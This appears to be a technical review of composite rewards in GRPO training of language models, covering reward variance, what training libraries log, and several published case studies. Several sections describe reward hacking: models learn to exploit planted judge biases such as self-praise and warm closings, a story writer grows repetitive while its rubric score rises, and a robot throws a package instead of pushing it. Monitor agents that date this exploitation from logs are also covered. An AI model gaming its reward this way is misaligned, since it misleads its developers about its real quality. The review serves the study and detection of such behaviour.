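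Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, extended the theory from the gradient to the speed of training. They proved that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the average reward variance to the power −1/3. Training can therefore be slow even with a reward model that ranks every pair of responses correctly, if it gives them nearly equal scores. In experiments with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the initial reward variance correlated at 0.98 with the gain in training reward after one pass through the data, and at 0.83 with the gain in a proxy for human preferences. These correlations come from only a handful of reward models. A perfectly accurate reward model with low variance raised the proxy more slowly than less accurate ones did.

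The main runs in that paper used RLOO, which compares each rollout with the others for the same prompt but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The researchers state that their conclusions also apply to GRPO, but GRPO's division by the standard deviation complicates the argument. Dividing the 2023 bound by the standard deviation leaves the standard deviation to the power of −1/3, which grows as the spread shrinks, so the bound no longer guarantees that GRPO's update is small. For 0/1 rewards, a low spread still means that most groups are all-pass or all-fail and provide no learning signal, but with a continuous score, GRPO can turn tiny differences into a full-sized update, as in the group of four.

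The gradient of a composite reward is the weighted sum of its components' gradients, and the 2023 bound applies to each component. Correctness therefore contributes at most its weight times C times its own standard deviation to the power 2/3. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the total reward. If style keeps that total standard deviation up while the standard deviation of correctness falls to zero, the contribution from correctness also falls to zero, and the division does not restore it.

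More reward variance does not guarantee faster learning. Razin and colleagues proved only that some variance is necessary. In *MMR1*, Leng, Wang and colleagues (2025) derive a minimum expected gain per step that is proportional to the reward variance, and use it to favour prompts that the model solves about half the time. But their derivation assumes that high variance implies a large gradient, which can be false. For example, a judge that assigned scores at random would produce plenty of variance and teach the model nothing.

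Later research has mostly focused on restoring the spread in rewards. *SCOPE-RL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) breaks hard problems into sub-questions with their own checkable answers, so rollouts can differ in reward even when they all miss the final answer. With this method, a larger share of groups had some spread than under ordinary GRPO.

Liang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Too Correct to Learn*, address the opposite case, where the model already solves most of its training problems. They generate half of each group normally and the other half by choosing with equal probability among several likely next tokens. The group's reward variance is then the average of the two halves' variances plus a quarter of the squared difference between their means (the law of total variance). If the normal half is always right and the exploratory half is right 75% of the time, the variance rises from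 zero to about 0.11. A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way solved 41.7% of a harder set of competition problems, compared with 26.6% after ordinary GRPO. The main training plots cover response length, randomness and test accuracy, so they are only indirect evidence that the added variance explains the improvement.

Imitation training before RL can restore the spread in rewards or remove it. It helped in the 2023 experiments because the models had almost never produced a good answer and began to produce some. But *RC-GRPO* (2026), which trains models to use software tools over several turns, describes how a model may give nearly the same response every time after heavy imitation training, so the whole group gets the same reward.

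## What do training libraries and published studies report about components?

A developer needs a reward component's mean and within-group spread at each training step to notice that the component is falling or has stopped varying. Widely used libraries log the mean by default. They also log a standard deviation for each component, but usually across the whole batch, and this can be large even when the component doesn't vary within any group.

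### What the libraries log

Hugging Face's TRL keeps a separate record for every scoring function. ms-swift, another open-source training library, does the same, according to the *GRPO* algorithm guide in its documentation.

A third library, verl, seems to log less. The open-source project AgentScope adapted a metrics function from verl's code and documents it in *trinity.trainer.verl.utils module*. The function reports the mean, maximum and minimum of the scores, rewards and advantages, but no standard deviations or separate components. Developers can add component scores themselves, because verl's reward code returns a dictionary of extra information along with the reward.

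| Library | Each component | Spread of the total | Share of groups with no spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRL, version 0.22.1 | Mean and standard deviation | Averaged over groups by default | Logged |
| TRL, later versions | Mean and standard deviation | Over the full batch | Logged |
| ms-swift | Mean and standard deviation over all rollouts | Averaged over groups | Logged |
| verl's metrics, as adapted by AgentScope | Nothing separate | Not logged | Not logged |

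TRL changed how it defines "reward_std", the spread of the total reward, but kept the name. Two runs with identical rewards can therefore have different "reward_std" curves if they used different versions of TRL.

The share of groups with no spread is also computed from the total reward. *DLER GDPO*, a page from NVIDIA's research group NVlabs, reproduces TRL code that adds up the weighted scores before computing each group's spread. A group of wrong answers therefore counts as having spread if some use the right tags and others don't. Hugging Face says a spread of zero means all the answers are correct or all are incorrect, which is accurate only if correctness is the whole reward.

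In Hugging Face's TRL library, a component gets its own curve only if the developer scores it in a separate function. The *TRL documentation* includes a configuration for reproducing parts of the DeepSeek-R1 training with two scoring functions, one for accuracy and one for format. TRL would log each score separately. If the developer added the two scores inside a single function, TRL would log only their sum.

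Separate curves can also expose a component that never runs. Hugging Face gives an example of training on maths and programming problems together, with one scoring function for each subject that skips the other's problems. The programming problems are labelled "code", but the programming function checks for "coding", so it would skip every problem. The TRL code that NVlabs reproduces ignores missing scores when it adds up the reward, so every programming rollout would total zero and the model would learn nothing from them. The aggregate curve could still rise as the maths improved, but the programming component would have no scores to plot.

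A component curve can also move because the component itself has changed. TRL passes each scoring function information about how far training has progressed, so that developers can make a reward stricter over time. A falling curve might then mean that the model got worse or that the reward became stricter.

Some other logged figures help explain a component's score. TRL and ms-swift both record the average response length and the share of responses cut off at the length limit. If the format score drops while more responses hit the limit, missing closing tags are a likely cause. Ghosh and colleagues' most accurate model had a low total reward, and these figures could have helped show whether truncation was the reason.

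### Different batches, identical logs

If a batch has two maths problems and the model always solves one and never solves the other, all rollouts for the same problem get the same correctness reward. ms-swift would still log a standard deviation of about 0.5 for correctness across the batch. A developer might wrongly conclude that correctness still distinguishes good rollouts from bad ones for the same problem.

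If correctness is the only component, another figure reveals the problem, because the share of groups with no spread is 100%. But that warning disappears once a second component varies. Add a format score with weight 0.5 and compare three possible batches:

| Batch | Problem 1, correctness | Problem 1, format | Problem 2, correctness | Problem 2, format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 |
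| B | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 |
| C | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 |

In all three, correctness and format each have a mean of 0.5 and a batch-wide standard deviation of 0.5. The mean total is 0.75, and no group has zero spread. Only the spread of the total differs:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of the total over the batch (later TRL) | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.25 |
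| Spread of the total within groups, averaged (ms-swift, older TRL) | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Spread of correctness within groups (not logged) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

Later versions of TRL produce identical reward logs for batches A and B. But the model learns to prefer correct answers when trained on A and learns nothing about correctness from B, because only format affects B's advantages.

ms-swift separates A from B but gives B and C identical logs. These two batches push the model in very different directions. In B, tagged rollouts get an advantage of +1 and untagged ones −1, whether or not they are right. In C, every correct rollout is untagged and gets +1, while every wrong one is tagged and gets −1, so training favours correct answers and discourages the tags.

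The batch-wide spread is useful when TRL is set to subtract the group's mean but divide by the standard deviation of the full batch. With that setting, the format advantages in B would be ±0.45 instead of ±1.

Developers can compute the missing within-prompt spread for each component by taking the standard deviation of its scores among each prompt's rollouts and averaging over the prompts. They can do this after a run in ms-swift, which has an option to save every prompt, response and component score. In TRL, a scoring function can log extra metrics, but according to comments in the code that NVlabs reproduces, the rollouts for one prompt may be split across several processes. The code therefore has to collect the scores for the whole group before computing the standard deviation, or the result will be wrong.

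Swift's worked example of this calculation contains an error. For a group of eight answers scored 0 or 1, with a mean of 0.5, it gives the standard deviation as 0.25, which is actually the variance. The standard deviation is 0.5, so the advantages are about ±1, not ±2 as printed.

### What the warning signs mean

verl-omni's *Training Metrics* gives some advice on reading these figures. It covers a related library for training image generators, which logs both the share of groups with no spread and the average within-group spread of the reward. It treats a share that stays above about 0.5 as a sign of saturation or of prompts with the wrong difficulty. It also describes a falling average spread as an early warning that usually appears before the share of zero-spread groups jumps.

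The threshold is only a rough guide. In the maths run that Yu and colleagues analysed, the share was above 0.5 from early on. A high share also has to be read alongside the mean, because the right response is harder prompts if the model nearly always succeeds and easier ones if it nearly always fails.

The early warning is more useful, especially for continuous scores, because a group whose scores differ only slightly never counts towards the share. A developer who watched only the share could miss the whole decline. For a composite reward, both figures would be more informative if the library computed them for each component.

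WalkingLabs' *B.4 Training Metrics Glossary*, a course reference for verl and similar libraries, recommends looking at held-out accuracy first. It lists dozens of metrics, including how evenly work is divided between processors, but no separate reward components for training. If the reward rises while held-out results stall, the glossary suggests checking response length and then the share of failed generations. Both checks are sensible, but neither would have identified the grounding score in Verma's search agent.

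### InternReviewer: which scores produced the gain?

A paper can include results that a training log usually can't, such as each component's score on test data before and after RL. *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (Su, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a technical report from Shanghai AI Laboratory, describes one model trained to write peer reviews of computer science papers and another trained to write the authors' replies. Both started from an open model with 30 billion parameters and could search an index of 593,092 manuscripts. The researchers used 72,000 training examples and kept 1,000 for testing.

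The reward adds four components without weights:

R = similarity + format + tool use + citations

| Component | How a review earns it |
|---|---|
| Similarity | A reward model compares the review with a human one and gives a raw score s, which becomes 2 × tanh(s/10), a value between −2 and 2 |
| Format | Up to 1 for including the five required sections, plus 0.5 if the text has 2,000 to 10,000 characters or minus 0.5 if it doesn't |
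| Tool use | +1 for four to six interaction steps, which allows one or two searches; −1 for no search; −0.6 otherwise |
| Citations | One score for whether the citations in the text match the reference list, and another for whether every reference appears in the search logs |

The training algorithm, GSPO, is a variant of GRPO that limits changes to the probability of a whole response instead of each token. It computes advantages from the total reward, as GRPO does. The components have no explicit weights, so each one's influence depends partly on its range.

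The test results allow an estimate of each component's contribution to the overall gain. The similarity figures below are approximate because they come from applying the reward formula to the average raw scores, −2.36 before RL and −0.91 after.

| Component of the review reward | Before RL | After RL | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | −0.46 | −0.18 | +0.28 |
| Format | 1.49 | 1.50 | +0.01 |
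| Tool use | 0.76 | 1.00 | +0.24 |
| Citations match the reference list | −0.93 | 0.79 | +1.72 |
| References appear in the search logs | −0.82 | 0.86 | +1.67 |
| Total (from unrounded figures) | 0.05 | 3.97 | +3.92 |

The two citation scores account for about 87% of the very large gain in the total, and similarity to a human review accounts for about 7%. The total rose mainly because the model learned to cite papers properly. This improves the reviews, since invented references make a review useless, but citing properly is a different skill from judging a paper well.

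The format reward could account for almost none of the first rise in the total, because the starting model already scored 1.4918 out of 1.5 for format. Tool use could add at most another 0.24.

By the end, the format and tool-use components had both reached their maximum. Their reported averages are exactly 1.5000 and 1.0000, and even one failure in the 1,000 test examples would have lowered the corresponding average. If the training rollouts also all earned the maximum on both, neither component was still affecting the advantages.

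Su and colleagues also scored the reviews with a second similarity model, which was not part of the reward. That score rose from 0.795 to 0.903, so the gain in similarity wasn't limited to the reward model used in training. On the training measure, InternReviewer was well ahead of GPT-5.2, with a raw score of −0.91 against −2.05, but on the second measure GPT-5.2 was ahead, with 0.948. This reversal would be expected if training had partly fitted InternReviewer to the quirks of its reward model, although two similarity models could also rank systems differently for other reasons.

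Both models compare the review with a human-written one, so neither directly tests whether the review's criticisms are correct. Automatic scores can't fully replace human judgment, so the researchers also designed a study in which human annotators choose the better of two reviews.

GPT-5.2 had the highest score on the second similarity measure despite a tool-use score of −0.55. The tool-use component counts steps and does not assess what the searches found. It can show that the model follows the intended procedure, but a perfect score is not evidence of better research.

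The format score has a different limitation, because it combines a test for required sections with a test for length. A review gets 0.5 if it has every required section but the wrong length, or the right length but none of the sections. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.55, probably because it included the sections but missed the length range. Separate scores would have shown whether this was the case.

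### ReasonXL: full weights, but no accuracy curve

*ReasonXL* gives enough detail about its reward for a reader to rebuild it. Besides the scores for correctness, language and format, there is a repetition penalty with weight 0.3:

R = 1.0 × accuracy + 0.2 × language + 0.1 × format + 0.3 × repetition

The language score is itself a weighted average, with weights of 0.6 for the reasoning and 0.4 for the rest of the response. The format score gives 0.1 for opening the reasoning block, 0.3 for closing it properly, 0.1 for a boxed answer and 0.5 for putting the reasoning before that answer. The repetition score ranges from −1 to 0 and penalizes repeated phrases, any token that makes up more than 15% of the response, and runs of the same character.

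With these definitions, a wrong answer scores at most 0.3 and a correct one at least 0.7, so a correct answer always scores higher, whatever the other components are. Many papers leave out the ranges of their scores, so readers can't check whether the same is true of their rewards.

The researchers first trained each model to imitate reasoning in the target language, then used RL on 20,000 translated maths problems with eight rollouts per problem. After RL, all eight combinations of model and language reasoned in the target language 100% of the time.

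Accuracy was more mixed. The Spanish version of the smaller model, SmolLM3-3B, did worse on two maths benchmarks after RL, even though RL had trained it on maths:

| Spanish SmolLM3-3B | After imitation | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning in Spanish | 78.3% | 100% |
| MT-Math100 | 57.4 | 53.5 |
| MGSM | 79.6 | 74.4 |
| Average of six benchmarks | 62.5 | 63.0 |

If the language score rose in line with the share of reasoning in Spanish, it added about 0.04 to the average reward. A fall of four or five percentage points in accuracy would subtract about as much. The total could have stayed flat while the model reasoned more in Spanish and gave fewer correct answers. Alternatively, accuracy may have risen on the training problems but not on the benchmarks. An accuracy curve from training would help distinguish these explanations, but the training details include the weights and settings without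 any component curves.

Some of the increase in Spanish reasoning may also have come from the prompt. The researchers gave the final models a system prompt in the target language, but did not give one to the models they tested after imitation training.

The paper also states that RL recovered most of the performance lost during imitation training in Spanish and French. Its own averages support this for only one of four cases:

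| Model and language | Points lost in imitation training | Points regained in RL | Share regained |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B, Spanish | 3.5 | 0.5 | 14% |
| SmolLM3-3B, French | 3.6 | 0.9 | 25% |
| OpenThinker3-7B, Spanish | 18.2 | 5.9 | 32% |
| OpenThinker3-7B, French | 22.5 | 13.3 | 59% |

The results in German and Italian were much better, with the final averages above those of the original models in all four cases.

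Each benchmark result is an average over five random seeds, but these seeds only vary how a finished model samples its answers, so the error bars can't show whether a second training run would have had the same problem in Spanish. The computing budget suggests that there was usually one RL run per model and language. A run of the larger model took about 29 hours on eight processors, or 232 processor-hours, and the total for that model was 928, exactly enough for one run in each of four languages.

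### What six projects disclose

The projects in this table all used composite rewards, and their accounts include some information about how the reward worked or failed. They are a convenience sample, so they can illustrate reporting practices but can't show how common each one is.

| Project | Formula and weights | Components during training | Evidence from outside the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
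| Su and colleagues | Full formula, all weights 1 | Analysis of each component's training dynamics | Second similarity model and human preference study |
| *ReasonXL* | Full formula and weights | No curves in the training details | Six benchmarks |
| Ghosh and colleagues | Points for each feature | Accuracy and total reward, but not format | Test accuracy and outside benchmarks |
| Yuan and colleagues | 70% of the weight on format, evidence alignment and reasoning | Averages for format and evidence alignment | Score on held-out claims |
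| Verma's search agent | Formula, with four of the five weights as symbols | Grounding and number of queries at selected steps | Exact match on held-out questions |
| OpenAI's GPT-4o update | Neither | None | Offline evaluations and user tests |

All six have some evidence from outside the training reward, although OpenAI's user tests were not fully independent of it.

The weights alone would not have revealed most of the problems. Verma does not specify four of the weights, but the figures for grounding and held-out accuracy still show that something went wrong.

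In two projects outside the table, component scores allowed researchers to notice declines in performance. Guo and colleagues, who developed DeepSeek-R1, saw programming performance fall as the helpfulness score rose, and Liu and colleagues saw correctness fall partway through a run.

Within-group spread is harder to find. The figures from Yuan and colleagues and from Yu and colleagues describe only the total reward.

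Few of these accounts include enough information to judge how much results vary between training runs. A single run can still be worth reporting, especially to document a failure, but a small difference between two single runs is weak evidence that one reward is better.

### Advice on recording rewards

NeMo Gym is NVIDIA's toolkit for testing and training models on tasks that a program can score. Its documentation, in *Multi-Reward Verification*, recommends that the scoring program return each component along with the total reward, because the total alone does not show which objective failed.

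In the guide's example, an agent must answer a question about the weather with exactly one tool call. It earns one point for correctness if a call names the right tool and city, one for valid arguments if the first call has them, and one for format if there is exactly one call and no other text. In the guide's illustrative results, the mean reward is 2.6 out of 3, with 0.8 for correctness, 1.0 for valid arguments and 0.8 for format, so the developer can see that the arguments need no work.

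In the same example, two very different mistakes can produce the same total. Correctness requires only one call to match, so an agent asked about San Francisco could request the weather in ten cities, including San Francisco, and score 2, losing only the format point. An agent that makes one well-formed call for the wrong city also scores 2. Their component scores differ, so recording those scores for each rollout would show which mistake the agent is making.

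In its guide, NVIDIA asks developers to return the components both in a dictionary, for training algorithms that handle several rewards, and in separate numeric fields, for the evaluation summary. The summary doesn't include values from the dictionary, so if a component is added only there, its average will be missing from the results even though the program calculated it correctly. NVIDIA also recommends using the same component names for every task in an environment.

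Returning the components does not by itself change what the model learns, because a standard GRPO trainer still uses only the total. The guide also advises against adding components that nobody will use, and says a single reward is simpler when pass or fail covers everything the developer wants.

Averages are easier to interpret alongside individual responses. TRL can add the reference answer and the extracted answer to a table of responses. For the garbled egg-seller answer, the table would show the extracted "1" beside the reference answer of 18. TRL doesn't log responses by default, so a developer has to turn this on before the run.

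## What can separate component curves still miss?

A component curve is still an average, and each score in that average reduces a whole response to one number. If a judge's score for writing quality rises, the curve looks the same whether the writing got better or the model learned to produce something that the judge overrates.

### Exploitation inside one component

In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write short stories. One version used an existing method, Rubrics as Rewards, in which a model judge reads each story alongside a list of criteria and gives it a single score from 0 to 1. While the training score rose almost to its maximum, the model's win rate against its starting version on a separate set of prompts did not consistently improve.

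The stories also became more repetitive after training. The score on a measure of repeated phrases rose from 11.51 to 13.58, about 18%. Some stories contained stray non-English tokens. In one, a junk fragment appears where the first sentence should say how long a journalist has covered odd local stories. The researchers give examples but don't report how many stories were affected.

According to GPT-5.2, the trained model still won 57.5% of comparisons with its starting version. The judge's score had therefore risen partly because the responses had improved, but it didn't reveal the problem of repetition. If this score had been one of several components, its curve would have looked like a success.

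Even when the judge's score is split into smaller components, their curves can miss a decline in overall quality. Motwani and colleagues also trained models on a single criterion each, such as plot coherence. Performance on that criterion improved steadily, but overall story quality peaked at around step 100 and then declined. The decline could have been a trade-off or exploitation, but in either case the curve for the trained criterion did not show it.

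The paper's own method, RcRL, has the judge compare pairs of stories on one criterion at a time and adds a new criterion every 100 steps. Its repetition score was 7.52, well below the starting model's. Because RcRL changes both how the judge evaluates stories and when each criterion is added, we can't tell from these figures which change reduced the repetition.

Pairwise scoring also prevents the component curve from showing whether stories are getting better or worse. Each story's score is the share of the other stories in its group that it beats. If every comparison has one winner and one loser, the group's mean is always 0.5, so the curve stays flat.

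### Finding planted biases in the logs

With an ordinary judge, nobody knows exactly when exploitation began, so it is hard to test whether anyone could have spotted it. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, solve this by planting a bias themselves. Their test environment, CHERRL, uses two judges. The first scores a response against a rubric. The second checks for one planted feature and gives a bonus of 1 if it is there and 0 if not:

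total = rubric score + 0.5 × bonus

The total imitates the score of a single biased judge. The researchers can see both parts, but training uses only the total.

The researchers tested four biases in separate runs on each of two datasets, one for instruction following and one of health questions. The biases favoured particular words, warm closing phrases, self-praise and a fixed three-part structure. A 4-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO learned to exploit the bias in six of the eight runs. The researchers suspect that in the other two, the model produced the favoured feature too rarely to learn that it increased the reward.

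The exploitation harmed performance in some runs. On IFBench, a separate test of instruction following, the model trained with the self-praise bias scored 23.7, compared with 31.7 for the starting model and 33.3 for the model trained the same way without a bias. On the health questions, two of the three models that exploited their bias still finished slightly above the starting model, but below the one trained without a bias.

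Wang and colleagues date the start of exploitation to the first step where the bonus adds at least a set amount to the average total and at least a set share of the top-scoring responses contain the feature. They try 12 combinations of thresholds, use the most common result as the reference date, and report the earliest and latest results as a range. The bonus is worth 0.5, so if it adds 0.10 to the average total, 20% of responses earned it. Neither condition requires the rubric score to have stopped rising, so the date marks when the feature became common, which may be before it became harmful.

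They then tested whether an AI agent could find that date from the logs. The agent has access to the prompts, responses, rubrics and total scores, but not the reward's two parts. It compares early responses with late ones, forms a hypothesis about what has changed, measures how common the change is at different steps, and narrows down when it began. The researchers compared the agent with Claude Code, a general coding agent, and with a simpler monitor that reads three responses at each of 16 evenly spaced steps and judges each step separately.

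| Run | Reference step (range) | CHERRL's agent | Claude Code with Opus | Simple monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 482 | 470 | 332 |
| Instructions, particular words | 116 (115–161) | 132 | 151 | 169 |
| Instructions, three-part structure | 301 (301–443) | 383 | 121 | 283 |
| Health, particular words | 91 (91–95) | 86 | 110 | No alert |
| Health, warm closings | 68 (68–79) | 75 | 90 | No alert |
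| Health, self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 454 | 450 | No alert |

The specialised agent's date fell inside the range in four runs and was five or six steps too early in the other two. The simple monitor missed half the cases, and giving it the total scores did not help. This makes sense because a warm closing line looks harmless in any one response and becomes suspicious only when the model has started to end nearly every answer that way.

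The agent was better at finding when the change happened than at identifying what had changed. In the run with warm closings, it attributed the change to padding with "meta-commentary". A second version, built on a different model, dated the self-praise in health answers to within one step but labelled it a formatting template. A developer who relied on that label could correct the wrong bias in the judge.

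The agent also read each log after training had finished, so the results don't show how soon it would have flagged exploitation during a run. The comparison covers only the six runs in which exploitation occurred, so it doesn't measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm on runs without it.

### Rare failures that barely move the mean

In the maths runs where Liu and colleagues saw correctness fall after about 400 steps, the reward also had a length component, which was 1 for responses of at most 4,000 tokens and 0 for longer ones. With GRPO, the average length score nearly reached its maximum within about 100 steps and stayed there. But the longest response in each batch began to grow sharply after roughly 400 steps.

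The average hid this for two reasons. First, the long responses were rare. Liu and colleagues used a batch size of 512 with 16 rollouts per problem. If the batch size counts problems, each step had 8,192 responses, and 80 of them could break the limit while lowering the average score by less than 0.01. Second, the score is all or nothing. A response of 4,001 tokens and one of 8,000, the training maximum, both get 0, so the curve would not move if the responses over the limit got longer.

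A single odd response can set the maximum length, so a plot of the 99th percentile (the length that only 1% of responses exceed) would be steadier. Plotting the share of responses over the limit would also help, if the scale were fine enough to tell 0.5% from 1%.

An average can also hide a failure concentrated in the hardest problems. When Liu and colleagues tested the trained model, 1.5% of its responses to MATH, a broad set of competition problems, exceeded 4,000 tokens, compared with 10.8% of its responses to the much harder AIME. A developer could see this pattern during training by plotting the length score separately for easy and hard problems.

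The longest responses began to grow at about the same time as correctness began to fall, but the curves can't show whether one caused the other.

### Three scores from one source

If every component rises, it is tempting to conclude that the model isn't gaming any of them. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, provide a good case for testing that inference. AgentLTL is a formal language for writing rules about how an AI agent uses tools, such as "search before answering". They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to carry out written procedures with simple arithmetic tools, using three components:

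| Component | Weight | What it measures | Start | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | 0.5 | Weighted share of the rules that the model followed | 0.511 | 0.770 |
| Correctness | 0.25 | 1 for the right answer, 0.1 for a wrong one in the right format | 0.296 | 0.728 |
| Closeness | 0.25 | Similarity between the model's tool calls and a reference sequence | 0.301 | 0.782 |

The joint rise rules out the pattern in Verma's account, where gains on some components may have hidden a loss on another. It is also evidence against any shortcut that raises only one score. A model that does better than another on one of these scores can do worse on the other. Before any training on this reward, DeepSeek-V4-Pro got 94.4% of the benchmark's answers right but scored only 0.735 for compliance, while Qwen3-Next-80B got 43.3% right and scored 0.874.

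One sample task shows how a second score can cover a gap in the first. The model has to pass three numbers, one at a time, to a tool that multiplies each by a second input, adds 11 and keeps the last two digits. The second input is 0, so the tool always returns 11 and the total is 33, whatever the three numbers were. The correctness score therefore can't show whether the model passed the right numbers, but the compliance score can because it checks the inputs to each call.

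But one error can affect all three components, because they depend on the same program. For each task, one Python program carries out the procedure and produces both the expected answer and the reference sequence of tool calls. The rules come from that sequence. Suppose the program stopped a loop one pass too early. The expected answer would be wrong, the reference sequence would be one call short, and the rules would require the wrong number of calls. A model would then lose points on all three components for following the written instructions correctly, and its scores on all three would rise if it learned to stop early.

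Nothing in the results suggests such an error, and tests on new tasks show that the model learned more than a fixed list of tool names and call sequences. Accuracy rose from 7.7% to 46.2% on two kinds of procedure that Elkoussy and Perez left out of training, and from 23.1% to 61.5% on familiar procedures with new tool names. However, the same kind of program also produced the answers for these tests, so a mistake in how it interprets procedures would affect these results too. An independent check would take fairly little effort, because a person could work through a few dozen tasks from the written instructions alone.

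The component averages can all rise even if some kinds of task don't improve. On the full benchmark, accuracy rose from 13.4% to 57.2%, but the trained model still solved none of the tasks that combine nested loops with branching.

### Numbers without behaviour

Eureka, a 2023 system for training simulated robots, uses component curves to revise its reward functions. A language model writes several reward functions as code, and the system trains a robot controller on each. It then gives the language model the values of each component at checkpoints during training, and the language model rewrites the reward. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) reports that rewards produced this way match or beat expert-written ones on standard tasks.

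Lee and colleagues argue that such statistics often can't show why a controller fails, because different failures can produce the same numbers. In one of their tasks, a humanoid robot must walk up to a package, stand behind it, keep contact and push it to a target. The robot trained with Eureka's reward threw the package. A component based on the package's distance from the target would reward the robot whether it pushed or threw the package there.

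Their alternative, RDA, divides the instruction into subtasks and has a model that can interpret video watch recordings of the robot. That model scores each subtask and describes what went wrong, and RDA uses the descriptions to revise the reward. Lee and colleagues reran Eureka with the same underlying model, instructions and computing budget:

| Tasks | Reward | Follows the instruction | Reaches the goal |
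|---|---|---|---|
| 12 tabletop tasks | RDA | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| | Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| | Written by people | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| 4 humanoid tasks | RDA | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| | Eureka | 0.47 | Slightly above 0.42 |
| | Written by people | 0.25 | 0.08 |

On the tabletop tasks, which are short, component statistics were nearly enough. On the humanoid tasks, the two systems reached the goal about equally often, but RDA's robots followed the instructions much more closely.

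Another experiment on two tasks, one from each set, isolates the effect of the recordings. Eureka scored 0.31 for following instructions. Starting each round from the best earlier controller raised this to 0.35, and adding the analysis of recordings raised it to 0.82. Dividing the instruction into subtasks raised it only to 0.84, but raised the success rate from 0.83 to 1.0.

The scores for following instructions probably overstate RDA's performance somewhat. GPT-4.1 assigns them by watching videos, and RDA chooses its rewards using GPT-5's scores for the same kind of video. Unlike Eureka, RDA therefore selects for something close to the final test. This can't explain the thrown package, which anyone can see on video, but it makes the exact size of the gap less certain.

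RDA still used the component values. In one round, its analysis cited a hand-contact score of 0.14 at one point and 0.25 slightly later, which showed that contact was weak. The video showed that the robot was leaning its torso against the package instead of using its hands. Reading transcripts could similarly reveal what a language model is doing. A few of Verma's search transcripts from step 1,000, for instance, might have shown whether the agent was copying from the first page it found.

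### What further checks add, and what they cost

A held-out metric can reveal exploitation that raises a training score, as exact match did for Verma's agent. But like OpenAI's user tests, it is a weak check if it shares the reward's biases. Wang and colleagues also tested their models on Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which a model judge compares responses. The model that had learned to praise itself scored 10.5, against 8.5 for the model trained without a bias, even though it scored almost ten points lower on IFBench, which tests instruction following. The researchers suspect that some of the habits their models learned also raise scores from Arena-Hard's judge.

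Human judgment avoids some of these shared biases but costs much more. Motwani and colleagues used 280 comparisons by GPT-5.2 for an automatic evaluation on one story benchmark. In their human study, three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories and rated them on seven criteria. They preferred RcRL's stories to the starting model's 70.5% of the time, and all three agreed on 70.8% of comparisons. The human study did not include the model with the raised repetition score, so it can't show how much readers minded the repetition.

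Samples of rollouts can reveal what the model is doing if they are well chosen. A random sample of 100 responses has a 37% chance of missing a fault that affects 1% of them, so it makes sense to add the longest and the highest-scoring responses. The samples should also come from throughout the run. In an exploratory test, a version of CHERRL's agent looked mainly at the first and last checkpoints and dated the exploitation to step 631, the end of training, instead of the reference date of step 116.

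Reading samples can be cheap. The specialised agent cost about 5 cents per run at the prices the researchers paid, compared with about $1.56 for Claude Code with Opus. Human readers take longer and may need to know what to look for. Five of the CHERRL researchers independently labelled 120 responses for the planted feature and all five agreed on 71% of them, but they had a definition of the feature, which a developer facing an unknown bias would lack.

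Component removal, which means training again without one component, is the most direct way to find out what that component does. In experiments on programming problems, Liu and colleagues trained one model with GRPO to pass tests within a length limit, and another with an added reward for code that runs without errors:

| Benchmark | Code with errors, without → with the added reward | Tests passed | Responses over the length limit |
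|---|---|---|---|
| Apps | 25.0% → 20.3% | 67.2% → 68.1% | 5.2% → 11.2% |
| CodeContests | 14.1% → 3.9% | 63.2% → 65.6% | 14.2% → 19.3% |
| Codeforces | 7.0% → 2.5% | 68.1% → 69.5% | 18.1% → 16.9% |
| Taco | 37.7% → 30.0% | 45.1% → 44.4% | 11.8% → 14.7% |

The added reward reduced errors on all four benchmarks and barely changed the share of tests passed. It also seems to have made responses longer, with more of them exceeding the length limit on three of the benchmarks. This side effect would not have appeared in a curve for the error component. A length curve from the same run could have shown it, but not that the error component caused it.

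Testing components by removing them takes at least one extra training run per component. Elkoussy and Perez needed about 317 GPU-hours for their run, so removing each of their three components in turn would take roughly 950 more. Detecting small differences would require repeated runs. Under GRPO, removing a component also changes the standard deviation that divides the rewards, so the two runs differ in more than the missing component.

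## Do fixed weights decide how much each component counts?

A developer who gives correctness a weight of 1 and format a weight of 0.5 presumably wants correctness to count twice as much. Under GRPO, it does only if the two scores vary by the same amount among the rollouts for a prompt and neither is correlated with other components. A component that varies more has a larger effect on the update than its weight suggests. The amount of variation changes as the model learns, so a component's influence can change while its weight stays the same.

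### From weights to correlations

*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) measures a component's influence by the correlation between its score and the advantage. A correlation near 1 means the rollouts with the highest scores on the component also get the highest advantages. Its theorem covers an unweighted sum, but weights are easy to add.

Subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation s do not affect a correlation, so a component's correlation with the advantage A equals its correlation with the total R:

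Corr(ri, A) = Cov(ri, R) / (si × s)

Here si is the standard deviation of component ri. Since R is the weighted sum of the components, this becomes

Corr(ri, A) = [wi si² + (the sum of wj Cov(ri, rj) over the other components)] / (si × s)

If the components are independent, the covariances are zero and the formula reduces to wi si / s. Only the product of weight and spread then matters, so doubling a component's spread has the same effect as doubling its weight.

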